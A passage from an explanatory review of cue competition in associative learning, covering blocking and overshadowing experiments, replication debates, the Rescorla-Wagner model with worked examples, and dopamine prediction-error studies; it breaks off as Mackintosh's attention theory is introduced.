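In overshadowing, an animal learns less about a cue when it is trained together with another cue than when it is trained alone. Unlike blocking, overshadowing needs no earlier training with either cue. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) gives the example of a tree with a distinctive shape and, in some seasons, a strong smell. If a squirrel first finds food there when both cues are present, the smell may overshadow the less noticeable shape. But if the squirrel first finds the tree in its odourless season, it learns to look for the shape. When the smell appears later, the shape blocks learning about it, even though the smell is more noticeable.

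Pavlov had reported that when a strong cue and a weak one were trained together, a dog might not respond to the weak one. Kamin suspected from summaries of the Russian experiments that some of those dogs had already learned about the strong cue, so the result might have been blocking. He therefore used rats with no previous training. After 16 trials with the light and the 80 dB noise together, the median ratio was 0.05 to the light and 0.25 to the noise, so the rats had learned about both. After eight trials with a 50 dB noise instead, the ratios were 0.03 to the light and 0.42 to the noise, so the light had almost completely overshadowed the noise. When Kamin then paired the 50 dB noise alone with shock, these rats learned about it no faster than rats that had never heard it.

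The 80 dB result may include partial overshadowing, since rats trained on the noise alone reached 0.02 in 16 trials. But removing one cue from a familiar pair weakens fear by itself, about as much as adding a cue does, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.02 does not measure competition alone. The further training with the 50 dB noise is better evidence because it shows that the rats had gained nothing measurable from eight pairings.

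Kamin suggested that overshadowing is blocking within a single run of training. Rats trained with the light alone reached full suppression by the fifth trial, before rats trained with the 50 dB noise alone showed much fear. If each cue gains strength at its own rate when the two are presented together, the light will predict the shock after a few trials, and the rats will stop learning about the noise because the shock no longer surprises them. Rats learn about the 80 dB noise and the light at similar rates, so neither cue becomes strong enough to block the other before both have been learned.

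Rats learn quickly about any cue, loud or quiet, when the shock is strong. Overshadowing should then disappear if it depends on rats learning about one cue before the other, but remain if the light simply makes a quiet noise harder to perceive. With a 4 mA shock, rats trained on the light together with either a 50 dB or an 80 dB noise almost completely stopped pressing when either cue came on alone. This supports Kamin's account, but the suppression ratio cannot fall below 0, so if both cues cause nearly complete suppression, it will not show a small difference in what the rats have learned about them.

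Rats also learned faster with the light and the 80 dB noise together than with either alone, which suggests that both cues contributed. When Kamin added the 50 dB noise to the light, it sped up learning under the strong shock but not under the weak one. The quiet noise could also compete with the light if rats learned about it first. The suppression ratio to the light was 0.21 when noise training came before the compound trials, compared with 0.06 when it came after.

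Blocking and overshadowing give the animal different evidence. In blocking, the earlier trials show that the noise alone predicts the shock. In overshadowing, the two cues always occur together, so the rat has no evidence about which one matters. It comes to rely on whichever cue it learns about faster. If that cue is the coffee instead of the milk, competition makes the mistake worse.

### Which animals to compare with

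Every demonstration of blocking relies on a control group to show how much animals would have learned about the added cue without the earlier training. Kamin's main comparison was with rats that had only compound trials. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, object that such rats have received fewer shocks. Repeated shocks might dull an animal's reaction to later ones, in which case the shock paired with the added cue would be less effective in the experimental group. They also describe problems with other controls.

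| What control animals experience before the compound trials | Problem |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They have had fewer outcomes and less time in the apparatus |
| The outcome without any cue | They may respond more to the added cue than animals with compound trials alone, perhaps because the box has become a signal for the outcome |
| The blocking cue without the outcome, and another cue with it | The blocking cue may lose its power to overshadow, which raises learning in the control group |
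| A different cue with the same outcome | If the two first-stage cues are similar, what the animals learn about one may carry over to the other and hide any blocking |

Maes and colleagues prefer the control in the last row and used it in all their experiments. With this control, both groups receive the same outcomes at the same stage, and both have learned about a cue before the compound trials. Blaisdell and colleagues used the same kind of control, with a tone and a series of clicks alternating as the two first-stage cues, so the objection about unequal shocks does not apply to their result.

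Kamin's result is less open than his main comparison suggests to the objection that earlier shocks had dulled the blocked rats' reaction to shock. Rats that had the noise trials last received the same total number of shocks as the blocked rats, but this comparison does not fully answer the objection because their extra shocks came after the light trials. Kamin also found that after noise and shock training, rats learned about the light as quickly as untrained rats did when it was paired with shock without the noise. If the 16 earlier shocks had dulled their reaction, they should have learned more slowly. The earlier training interfered with learning about the light only when the noise was present too.

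### Fifteen failures to find blocking

Maes and colleagues wanted a reliable blocking procedure for studying the psychology and brain mechanisms behind blocking. They ran 15 experiments in Leuven and Los Angeles but found no statistically significant blocking effect in any of them. Some of them had produced blocking before, and they had expected little trouble. In each experiment, the experimental animals learned that cue A predicted an outcome, while the controls learned the same about cue B. Both groups then received A together with a new cue, X, followed by the outcome, and were tested with X alone.

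| Experiments | Animals in each | Outcome | Cues A and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 20–24 mice | Shock | One light, one sound |
| 5–6 | 24 rats | Shock | Two sounds |
| 7–10 | 8 rats | Shock | Two sounds |
| 11–14 | 12 or 24 rats | Food | Two sounds |
| 15 | 60 rats | Food | A sound, then a light |

A result that is not statistically significant may mean only that an experiment was too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which here compare how probable the data are if blocking occurs with how probable they are if it does not. The Bayes factor for all 15 experiments combined was 0.13, so the data are nearly eight times as probable without blocking as with it. No experiment on its own gave substantial evidence for blocking, and four gave substantial evidence against it.

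The last experiment exactly replicated a successful one that Taylor and colleagues published in 2008. The researchers registered their plan in advance and chose a sample large enough to have more than a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Rats had 150 pairings of a sound with food, then 50 pairings of a sound and a light together with food. In the second phase, the blocking group heard the same sound as before and the controls heard a new one. When the light later came on alone, neither group put their heads into the food tray more often than before it came on. After only ten pairings of the light alone with food, the rats put their heads in slightly but reliably more often when it came on, which shows they could learn about the light.

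This is a failure to replicate blocking, but it is weak evidence against cue competition. The control rats had learned almost nothing about the light, so the blocking group could not have learned noticeably less. The researchers suggest that the sound had overshadowed the light in both groups. The controls also barely responded to X in two of the mouse experiments. However, leaving out all three experiments changes the combined Bayes factor only slightly, to 0.16. Also leaving out the experiments in which both groups responded very strongly to X raises it to 0.20.

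The researchers who reported the 15 failures still argue that blocking is real. They had been involved in 11 earlier demonstrations, and adding these to the failures raises the Bayes factor to more than 100 in favour of blocking. They argue that the effect depends on conditions that nobody has properly mapped, and that the literature makes it look more robust than it is. Others who failed to find such a famous effect may have blamed their procedure and not published the result.

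### Whether two sounds can block each other

Soto (2017), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of the failures were to be expected. In ten of the 15 experiments A and X were both sounds, whereas Kamin had used a noise and a light. An animal may treat a light and a sound as two separate things, and so expect the same outcome after the pair as after the sound alone. Two sounds may instead blend into something new. The expectation then carries over only partly, so the outcome is still somewhat surprising and the animal learns more about the pair. In simulations, three models that allow for such blending produced weaker blocking when the cues were similar.

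Part of the evidence for this comes from summation, in which an animal responds more to two separately trained cues together than to either alone. Summation is well established in Pavlovian conditioning, and Bach Lab's *Benchmark list* (2026) gives it an A grade. But in a 1994 experiment by Kehoe and colleagues, rabbits showed summation with cues from different senses and not with cues from the same sense, as one would expect if similar cues blend. Soto acknowledges that he knew of no direct test of whether blocking itself is weaker with cues from the same sense.

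If we exclude the three experiments in which controls barely responded, only two remain, both in mice, where a light should have blocked a tone. Soto thinks the tone may have been so much more noticeable than the light that it disrupted the fear the mice had learned. LoLordo, Jacobs and Foree found in 1982 that lights do not easily block tones in fear conditioning.

In their reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) point out that they had modelled their experiments on published studies in which one sound did block another. The models predict a complete absence of blocking only when blending is extreme, and they include no rule for predicting when it will be. Summation has also occurred with cues from a single sense in some experiments with pigeons and rats. Two of Soto's three models predict that both groups will respond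 little to X when blending is extreme, but the animals in the ten experiments responded to it strongly. The few direct tests in honeybees suggest that similarity has little effect on blocking.

Maes and colleagues also argue that so many failures were very unlikely to be due to chance. They estimate that each of the ten experiments with two sounds had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, so the probability that all ten would miss it is at most 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%. The 70% estimate is based on effect sizes in published studies, which are probably too large if journals mainly publish successes, as the same researchers suspect. Four of the ten experiments also had only four rats in each group. If the true chance of detection were 30% per experiment, all ten would miss blocking about 3% of the time.

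Soto's explanation is plausible for some of the failures but is not an established limit on blocking. The case for it would be stronger if one experiment had compared similar and dissimilar cues, with enough animals to detect a weak effect. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* (2025) also found no blocking when people learned to navigate a virtual pool using purely visual landmarks, but its design leaves other explanations open, including that people form a mental map. Both sides agree that how noticeable the cues are probably matters. A may overshadow X in both groups if A is much more noticeable, as seems to have happened in the 60-rat experiment, and X may be hard to block if it is much more noticeable than A.

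### How much training blocking needs

Experiments with mice give clearer evidence on how the type of cue and the length of training affect blocking. In *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016) first gave mice 80 or 200 pairings of one cue with a sucrose pellet. They then added a second cue for 80 trials, still with food, and later tested the second cue without food. They ran two experiments, each with 48 mice in three groups, and counted how often the mice put their heads into the food tray.

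| First cue | Added cue | Blocking after 80 pairings | Blocking after 200 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Noise | Not reliably | Yes |
| Noise | Light | Yes | Yes |

The mice in the first experiment responded to the light about equally after 80 and 200 pairings, and only the blocking test showed that the longer training had made a difference. A response can therefore level off while the animal is still learning. St. Claire-Smith and Mackintosh had earlier found the same for fear. Rats had already reached their maximum fear of a tone and a light together, but more shocks still increased their fear of each when it was presented alone.

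This weakens one of the checks that Maes and colleagues made. In the experiments for which they had records, they confirmed that responses to cue A had stopped rising before X appeared, and took this as evidence that A fully predicted the outcome. Sanderson and colleagues show that responses can level off before it does. The two unexplained mouse experiments also used a light to block a sound, the combination that needed more training. The comparison is only rough, because mice learn about shock in far fewer trials than about food, so neither 80 nor 200 trials is a threshold for both.

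The control groups in the mouse study are reassuring. In the first experiment, all mice received the same amount of food, and the controls learned about a different cue before the compound trials. The second experiment used the same design for half of the mice, but for the other half, the controls stayed in their home cages until the compound trials. The type of control made no significant difference to the result. However, blocking of the light was visible only in the last two seconds of each ten-second test, because even the control mice responded little before then.

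How researchers measure the response may also matter. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, criticises Maes and colleagues for their choice of cues, their single control procedure and their use of several test trials. Kamin used only the first test trial because he thought later ones added little to the differences between groups once the cue had come without a shock. Maes and colleagues averaged three or four trials in most of their fear experiments and ten in their food experiments. A difference that fades quickly would be harder to see in such an average, though Kamin noted that including all four of his test trials would not have changed any conclusion.

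Blocking occurs in insects as well as mammals. In *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* (2015), crickets learned that a visual pattern signalled a reward, and then had four trials with an odour added to the pattern. They developed no significant preference for the odour, whereas crickets that had first received the pattern and the reward separately did. Rescorla's objection to unpaired controls applies here, because the crickets in the control group might have learned that the pattern meant no reward, which could have increased their learning about the odour. But the blocked crickets also preferred the odour less than crickets that had only the compound trials, and this comparison avoids the problem.

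The way trials are arranged can determine whether competition appears, even within one species. *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues* (2021) describes an experiment in which trials followed one another closely. By the end of training, rats that started the trials themselves responded less to the blocked cue than to a comparison cue, whereas rats that waited for the trials responded to both about equally. Each rat served as its own control, so group differences in the general tendency to respond cannot explain the result.

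Some learning from pairings shows no cue competition. In *Attribute Conditioning is insensitive to cue competition* (2025), participants saw cartoon characters pictured with healthy or unhealthy foods and later rated how healthy the characters seemed. Some new characters appeared beside one already paired with the same kind of food, while others appeared in pairs in which both characters were new. In this within-participant test of blocking, the earlier pairings did not stop people from transferring the food's healthiness to the added character.

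## Shared prediction error: the Rescorla-Wagner model

Kamin concluded that a shock teaches a rat something only if it comes as a surprise. That left open how to measure surprise, and how much each cue gains when several come before the same shock. Rescorla and Wagner answered both questions in 1972, in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, with a single equation:

ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

V_i is the associative strength of cue i, or how much of the outcome the cue has come to predict, and ΔV_i is the change in that strength on one trial. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that simulates conditioning experiments, defines the other terms roughly as follows.

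| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α_i | How noticeable cue i is. A loud noise has a larger α than a quiet one |
| β | How effective the outcome is. It can take one value when the outcome occurs and another when it does not |
| λ | The most associative strength the outcome can support. It is larger for a stronger outcome, and 0 when there is none |
| ΣV | The strengths of all the cues present on the trial, added together |

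The part in brackets is the shared prediction error, the outcome received minus the summed prediction of all cues present. The same error changes the strength of every cue present, while the strengths of absent cues stay the same. Clark Hull's 1943 rule and Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller's 1951 rule instead used the difference between the outcome and each cue's own strength, λ − V_i, so other cues didn't affect how much a cue's strength changed.

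A positive error raises the strength of the cues present and a negative error lowers it, sometimes below zero. A cue with negative strength predicts that the outcome will not come. The learner needs only one number for each cue, not a tally of past trials, which helps with a problem for Rescorla's earlier view that animals learn contingencies. The textbook chapter *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning* points out that animals sometimes learn from a single pairing, before they have anything to compare it with. Under the 1972 rule, the first pairing produces the largest error and so the most learning.

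### Blocking, trial by trial

Suppose αβ is 0.3 for every cue, λ is 1, and cue A starts with no strength. On the first trial, the error is 1, so A gains 0.3. On the second, the error is 0.7, so A gains 0.21 and reaches 0.51. Each trial leaves 70% of the previous error, so V_A is 1 − 0.7ⁿ after n trials and 0.972 after ten.

The experimenter now adds cue X. The combined prediction is 0.972, so the error is 0.028 and each cue gains about 0.008. Over further trials, the two cues share the remaining error equally, and X ends up with about 0.014. In a control animal trained only on the compound, the initial error is 1, so each cue gains 0.3 on the first trial, and both finish at 0.5.

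| Training before the compound trials | Error on the first compound trial | V_X after one compound trial | V_X in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 4 trials with A | 0.240 | 0.072 | 0.120 |
| 10 trials with A | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| 10 trials with A, then a stronger outcome (λ = 2) | 1.028 | 0.308 | 0.514 |

If each cue had its own error, X would reach 0.94 after eight compound trials in each of the first three rows, and there would be no blocking. The strengths calculated with a shared error follow the same order as Kamin's results, including partial blocking after four noise trials and renewed learning when he made the shock stronger. The rule does not specify how strength turns into behaviour, so these values do not predict suppression ratios. Researchers usually assume only that an animal responds more to a stronger cue.

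The calculation also predicts that one compound trial should be enough to reveal blocking, because X gains 0.008 on the first trial while the control's X gains 0.3. Azorlosa and Cicala (1986), in *Blocking of conditioned suppression with 1 or 10 compound trials*, explain that this prediction distinguishes the rule from theories in which an animal must first discover that X is redundant.

### Overshadowing and unequal salience

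When two cues start from zero and always occur together, the model multiplies the same error by each cue's α on every trial, so their strengths stay in the same ratio as their saliences. If αβ is 0.4 for a light and 0.1 for a quiet noise, the light gains four times as much as the noise on every trial, and their strengths approach 0.8 and 0.2. Either cue would approach 1 if trained alone.

| | Alone, after 8 trials | Together, after 8 trials |
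|---|---|---|
| Light (αβ = 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Quiet noise (αβ = 0.1) | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The model differs in detail from Kamin's account, in which rats learn about the light quickly and it then blocks a quiet noise. In the model, the light takes its larger share from the first trial. The rule also implies that cues of equal salience overshadow each other, each gaining half of what it would have gained alone. Kamin found strong fear of both the light and the 80 dB noise after training them together, which seems to contradict this. But if half of the possible strength is already enough to stop a rat pressing the lever, the suppression ratio will not show the loss. This would also explain why overshadowing disappears under a strong shock. The noise still has only a fifth of the total, but a fifth of a much larger λ may be enough to stop the rat.

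The rule predicts no overshadowing on the first trial. No cue predicts the outcome yet, so the error is 1 whether a cue is presented alone or with others, and each cue gains the same associative strength either way.

### How the rule produces ΔP

The surroundings can be treated as one more cue, S, which is present all the time. Let p₁ be the probability of the outcome in a period with the cue of interest, and p₀ its probability in a period without it. If λ is 1 and learning is equally fast whether or not the outcome occurs, the average error is

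with the cue: p₁ − (V_S + V_cue)

without the cue: p₀ − V_S

The rule changes the cue's strength only when the cue is present, so that strength stops drifting when V_S + V_cue = p₁. The surroundings are present in both kinds of period. Once the average error with the cue is zero, only the periods without it can still change V_S, which settles at p₀. Subtracting one result from the other gives

V_cue = p₁ − p₀ = ΔP

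An animal could therefore behave as though it had calculated the contingency without estimating a probability. The salience of the cue and the share of the session it occupies affect how quickly the associative strengths approach their final values, but not what those values are. Individual trials keep moving the strengths above and below these values, so the result holds on average, and most closely when αβ is small.

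The next table applies this to the ten groups in Rescorla's 1968 experiment, which he named after their values of p₁ and p₀. The last column drops the assumption of equal rates. If β is β₊ when the outcome occurs and β₋ when it does not, the associative strength of a cue followed by the outcome with probability p settles at pβ₊ / (pβ₊ + (1 − p)β₋) instead of at p.

| Group | V of surroundings, equal rates | V of tone, equal rates | V of tone, β₊ four times β₋ |
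|---|---|---|---|
| .4-0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| .4-.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| .4-.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| .2-0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| .2-.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| .1-0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| .4-.4, .2-.2, .1-.1, 0-0 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions fit the differences that Rescorla found, including the greater fear in Group .1-0 than in Group .4-.4, but they make different predictions for other pairs of groups. Equal learning rates predict more fear of the tone in Group .4-.1 than in Group .2-0, while unequal rates predict less, even though Group .4-.1 has the larger ΔP. Rescorla did not report an individual test of that pair, so his experiment supports the rule but does not show that associative strength equals ΔP.

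The model also predicts several results that are hard to explain if animals merely count pairings. If shocks come only in the absence of the tone, p₁ is 0 and V_cue is −p₀, so the tone becomes a signal of safety, as it did for the dogs in Rescorla and LoLordo's experiment. If a light announces every extra shock, V_S returns to 0 and the tone's strength can rise to p₁, which is consistent with the experiments on signalled shocks and food. The model also allows a temporary spurious association, because a tone that happens to come with the first shock gains 0.3 at once and loses it only over further trials. This fits the finding that chance pairings do the most harm early in training.

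### The relative validity effect needs unequal rates

Equal learning rates give the simple result for ΔP, but they lead to the wrong prediction for the experiment by Wagner and his colleagues in which a light always came with tone A or tone B. Suppose the three cues are equally salient and the surroundings have no strength. Whenever a tone's strength changes, the light's changes by the same amount, so V_light = V_A + V_B throughout training.

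When the tones are informative, the strengths of the light and tone A must sum to 1, and those of the light and tone B must sum to 0. Adding these equations gives 2V_light + V_A + V_B = 1. Since V_A + V_B = V_light, this becomes 3V_light = 1, so the light ends at one third. When the tones are uninformative, each pair must sum to 0.5. The two equations still add up to 1, so the light ends at the same value. However, the animals responded much less to the light when the tones were informative.

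If learning is four times as fast when the outcome occurs, each uninformative pair settles at 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the light rises to 0.53. With informative tones the light stays at 0.33, because the tones fully predict whether the outcome occurs and the rates affect only the speed of learning. The model can therefore reproduce either an exact ΔP or the relative validity effect, but not both with the same values of β. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar conflict in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*. The model needs unequal rates to explain relative validity, but equal rates to explain why animals respond to a pair of cues in proportion to the summed rates of food that each has signalled.

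The freedom to choose β also makes the rule harder to refute. Kamin's rats had trouble learning that a noise they already feared was now dangerous only when a light came with it. If αβ is 0.3 on every trial, the light's associative strength should reach about 0.66 after eight trials of noise and light with shock and eight of noise alone without it. If αβ is only 0.03 on the trials without shock, the light reaches about 0.11, because fear of the noise hardly fades and little prediction error remains to strengthen the light. The lower αβ fits Kamin's rats, but the rule did not require it in advance.

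### Overexpectation: losing strength despite reward

The rule implies that a cue can lose strength even when the same outcome still follows it, an effect psychologists call overexpectation. Suppose an animal has learned separately that A predicts one food pellet and that B predicts one pellet, so each has a strength of 1. When A and B first appear together, the animal expects two pellets. If it gets one, the error is −1, and each cue loses 0.3. Over further trials, both fall toward 0.5.

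*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla paired two cues, A and B, with reward individually and then as a compound. The animals later responded less to each cue on its own. An account based on pairings predicts no such loss, because the compound trials only added pairings of A and B with reward. Calculating ΔP for each cue separately doesn't predict a loss either, since reward followed each cue every time.

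Sanderson and colleagues tested 32 mice, using each as its own control. The mice first learned that cues A, X and B each predicted a sucrose pellet and that Y did not. They then had 27 trials with A and X together and 27 with B and Y together, always followed by one pellet. The mice should expect two pellets from A and X but only one from B and Y, so only the first pair should cause an error. In the first of these sessions, the mice put their heads into the food tray more during A and X than during B and Y, as one would expect if they were adding two predictions. By the third session, this difference had reversed. When the experimenters later presented A and B alone without food, the mice responded less to A than to B.

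Y might have become a signal that no food was coming, which would have helped B gain strength and exaggerated the difference between A and B. A later experiment replaced Y with a new cue, and the mice again responded less to A than to B.

The same study is evidence against treating the trial as the rule's unit. In the first experiment, A and X each lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended with a pellet for one group of mice. For the other group, they lasted 10 seconds and ended with a pellet half of the time. If strength followed the probability of food per trial, the second group would expect about 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 pellet from the compound, which is what they received. Faster learning on rewarded trials would push each strength above 0.5, but the effect should still have been smaller in this group than in the first. It was about the same in both, and the data favoured no difference over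 a larger effect in the first group by about three to one. Both groups had received one pellet per 20 seconds of cue, so their expectations during a cue seemed to depend on food per unit of time. Gallistel objects to ΔP on similar grounds. The mice also learned about probability, however. In later experiments, when a cue ended without food, they searched the tray more just afterwards if that cue had always brought food before.

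Overexpectation does not erase what the animal first learned. *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* cites Rescorla's observation that rats' responding to the cue recovers on its own after a delay. If the cue's associative strength had simply fallen from 1 to 0.5, the animal would have kept no record of the original value, and responding would not recover.

### The same rule in engineering

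In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a method for adjusting the weights of a simple adaptive circuit. In 1981 the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is essentially the same. Milin, Tucker and Divjak (2020), in *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions*, trace the match to Rescorla and Wagner's decision to sum over all the cues present. The engineering version is

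Δw_i = η x_i (d − Σ w_j x_j)

Here w_i is the weight on input x_i, d is the desired output and η sets the size of each step. If x_i is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, the weights are associative strengths, d is λ, and η is αβ.

Widrow and Hoff wanted to reduce the squared error, ½(λ − ΣV)². Raising the strength of a cue that is present changes this error at the rate −(λ − ΣV), while raising the strength of an absent cue has no effect on it. A small step of gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of λ − ΣV to the strength of every cue that is present, which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. With equal learning rates, an animal that follows this rule is in effect fitting a linear regression trial by trial. The strength of the surroundings is the intercept and the strength of the cue is the slope, which equals ΔP when the cue is either present or absent.

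The regression view also separates the effects of the evidence from those of the starting point. In the blocking experiment, the trials with A alone show that A predicts the whole outcome, so the only strengths that fit every trial are 1 for A and 0 for X. In the control animal, the cues always appear together, so any two strengths that add up to 1 fit perfectly. When cues are inseparable like this, a shared error limits their total credit but doesn't identify the true cause. The rule arrives at 0.5 each only because both cues started at 0 and were equally salient. If X had been four times as salient, it would have finished at 0.8, even if A were the true cause.

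The order of trials also matters, unlike in a regression fitted to all the trials at once. If the compound trials come first and the A-alone trials come later, the strength of A rises to 1 while that of X stays at 0.5, because the rule never changes the strength of an absent cue. One of the main tests between theories is whether animals then revise what they learned about X, an effect called backward blocking.

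Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list applications of the rule well beyond conditioning, including verbal learning, social psychology, judgments of correlation and the aftereffects of looking at colours. *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (1995) notes that researchers had begun to judge neural network models by whether they were equivalent to the rule. The review objects to this because the rule's usefulness in prompting research does not make it correct.

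### Dopamine neurons and the blocked cue

Many of the midbrain neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine fire in a pattern that resembles a prediction error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes recordings from macaques that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague discussed in the 1990s. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, did not change their firing when the monkey fully expected the reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. But in a task with one cue, a neuron that tracks errors is hard to distinguish from one that gets used to a reward after many pairings. Blocking separates the two possibilities because it gives two cues the same number of pairings with reward but different prediction errors.

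Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz made this comparison in monkeys, using pictures and fruit juice (*Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, 2001). Juice followed picture A but not picture B. The experimenters then showed A with a new picture, X, and B with another new picture, Y, and gave juice equally often after both pairs. Afterwards they showed X and Y alone without juice. The monkeys licked the juice spout for a median of 323 milliseconds in the two seconds after Y appeared, and 0 after X. They had looked at all four pictures, so they had not overlooked X.

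The experimenters tested 85 dopamine neurons with both of the added pictures.

| Response when the picture appeared | Neurons |
|---|---|
| To Y but not X | 39 |
| To both | 16 |
| To neither | 30 |
| To X but not Y | 0 |

Of the 16 neurons that responded to both, 13 had responded to B before juice ever followed it. They may have been reacting to a resemblance between the pictures rather than to what X predicted.

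Firing when juice was due also tracked the prediction error. Early in compound training, 19 of 38 neurons fired more when juice followed B and Y, but only 9 did so when it followed A and X. When the experimenters later withheld juice, 30 of the 85 neurons fired less after Y, and only one did so after X. In the rule's terms, V_Y was high, so withholding juice after Y produced a negative error, while V_X was close to zero, so withholding it after X produced little error.

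Rescorla's objection to unpaired controls applies here, as it did to the cricket experiment, because the monkeys may have learned that B meant no juice. That could exaggerate the gap between X and Y, but it would not explain why they learned so little about X after many pairings with juice.

### Restoring learning by stimulation

Recordings can show that dopamine neurons fire when animals learn, but not that the firing causes the learning. The review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that researchers long lacked a way to control these cells precisely enough to test this. Optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, gave them that control. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used it to create a prediction error where the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts none.

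Rats first learned to go to a port for sucrose during a sound. The experimenters then presented a visual cue together with the sound and kept the sucrose the same, which normally blocks learning about the new cue. In one group, they used light to stimulate dopamine neurons for one second, at 20 pulses per second, each time sucrose arrived on these compound trials. A second group received the same stimulation between trials. A third received light pulses at the same moments as the first, but lacked the gene that would have made their dopamine neurons sensitive to light.

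On the first test with the visual cue alone, rats stimulated during the reward spent more time in the port than either control group, and the control groups did not differ reliably from each other. All three groups had the same number of pairings and the same amount of sucrose, and the second control group received the same amount of stimulation at a different time, so only stimulation during the reward restored learning.

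The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The difference between the groups fell just short of significance when averaged over all three test trials. When the team earlier demonstrated ordinary blocking with the same procedure, the pattern was reversed, with a clear difference over three trials but not on the first alone.

The researchers tested whether the stimulation worked by making the sucrose more enjoyable, which would be like raising λ. They stimulated dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavours, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. In another test, they replaced the expected sucrose with water, which should produce a negative error. Rats that received stimulation with the water kept going to the port, while the other groups soon slowed down. The stimulated rats were still quicker to enter the port the next day, without stimulation.

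Learning from negative errors may also depend on the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. In *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning driven by negative prediction error*, researchers infused the drug clonidine there during the compound sessions of an overexpectation experiment. On the first day, treated and untreated animals both responded more to the compound than to a single cue, so both were adding the predictions. The treated animals then lost less of their response to the individual cue than the untreated animals did.

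### What the restored learning contains

The Rescorla-Wagner rule represents a cue's strength as a single number, but later stimulation experiments suggest that a rat learns something more specific. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency* (2024), Millard, Hoang and colleagues taught nine rats that one light signalled sucrose pellets and another signalled grain pellets. They then added a new sound to each light and stimulated dopamine neurons at 20 pulses per second when one of the two rewards arrived. The rats later spent more time in the food port during the sound from the stimulated trials than during the other sound. The statistical support was modest (p = 0.047 in a one-tailed test), but the team repeated the result in other rats.

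The researchers then used lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to give some of them an aversion to the food that had followed the stimulated sound. Those rats spent less time in the port when they heard the sound. The sound had therefore come to signal that particular food, not just something good.

Stimulation of this kind was also a poor reward. In another experiment with 11 rats, those offered 20 pulses per second pressed a lever for it when one press was enough, but largely gave up when they had to press five or ten times. The same rats kept working for sucrose, and rats offered 50 pulses per second kept working for the stimulation. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments with consistent results. Stimulation helped rats connect a cue with whatever came next, even another, neutral cue, but did not make the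 first cue valuable.

These results support the idea that an error signal at the time of the outcome drives learning, and that blocking occurs when the signal is missing. They fit less well with the view that the signal is simply λ − ΣV, a single quantity of reward. Dudhabhate and Costa add that dopamine neurons differ depending on which part of the brain they connect to, and that many do not signal reward errors. Dopamine release in one target region also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the standard account did not predict.

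### What the rule cannot do

The rule does not represent time within a trial. It treats a tone that ends just before food the same as one that ends a minute earlier, unless the person using it assigns them different saliences. Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference learning, developed in the 1980s, removes this limit by comparing predictions from one moment to the next. It also handles second-order conditioning, in which a light paired only with an already trained tone, never with food, comes to produce a response of its own. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that the light will instead gain negative strength, because the tone leads the animal to expect food and none comes.

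The rule also cannot produce latent inhibition, in which an animal that has heard a tone many times with no consequence later learns more slowly that the tone predicts something. During the early exposures, the animal expects nothing and nothing happens, so the error is 0 and the tone's strength does not change. The tone's salience, α, does not change either, because the rule treats each cue's salience as constant.

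Because the Rescorla-Wagner model represents the outcome as a single number, it also mispredicts some forms of unblocking. If the added cue X appears when the reward changes to a different one of equal strength, the error is 0 and blocking should continue. If X appears when the reward becomes smaller, the error is negative and X should become a signal for less food. Yet experimenters have found unblocking in both situations, though not in every laboratory that changed the type of outcome.

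Because the model adds the strengths of the cues present, it cannot represent some simple patterns. For example, if food follows a tone alone and a light alone but never the two together, the tone and the light would each need a strength of 1, yet their sum would have to be 0. The usual fix is to treat the combination as a third cue, whose strength can then settle at −2. Fixman and colleagues include this option in their program.

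## Other explanations of cue competition and the tests between them

The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains blocking by the absence of a prediction error. Attention theories explain the same experiments by proposing that the animal stops processing the added cue. In the comparator theory, the animal learns about the cue but doesn't show it. Other researchers propose that animals infer causes from all the evidence they have seen, or that they learn by looking back from each outcome to the cues before it.

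### Attention to good predictors

In 1975 the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals learn faster about cues that have proved to be good predictors. Each cue has its own error instead of a shared one:

ΔV_X = α_X (λ − V_X)

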